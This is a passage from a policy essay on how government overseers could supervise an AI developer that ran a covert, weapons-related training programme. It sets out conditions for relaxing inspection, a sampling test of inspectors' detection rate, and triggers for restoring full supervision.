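The objections are strongest when the company has done nothing except build a powerful model. It seems right to reserve resident inspectors and monitors for developers that have already hidden something, and to ask the rest only for records and protected reporting channels. This makes a first covert programme easier to miss, but putting government inspectors in every AI company would give officials a lot of power they could abuse.

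### Reducing supervision and bringing it back

The passage of time is a poor reason to relax. Taiwan kept its reactor for a decade without completing the change of fuel. An overseer should reduce supervision only when:

- the developer has finished every step it promised, in front of witnesses;
- its job logs, cloud bills and staff records have agreed for at least two years, apart from gaps it could explain;
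- the people who ordered the programme no longer control staff, chips or weights;
- tests show that the supervision would probably catch a new programme.

The overseer could test the inspectors by having a trusted employee run harmless undeclared jobs. If the inspectors find all 20 of 20, the overseer can be 95 per cent confident that they would catch at least 86 per cent of similar jobs, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. People with something to hide would probably disguise their jobs better, so the inspectors might catch a smaller share of those.

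The overseer can then withdraw the resident inspectors, and later the random checks. Job logs, approval for weapons-related training and a safe way for employees to report should remain as long as the company builds models that could be turned into weapons tools.

Full supervision should resume immediately, even without proof of a new programme, if the company refuses to admit inspectors, cannot explain missing logs, or retaliates against an employee who reported a concern, or if there is an unapproved copy of the weights. Other signs justify a closer look, such as members of the old team working together again, purchases of the kind of data the programme used, or chips rented through another company. The settlement should list these triggers, because officials who would rather avoid a confrontation will find it harder to explain away an event that both sides have already agreed to treat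 as serious.
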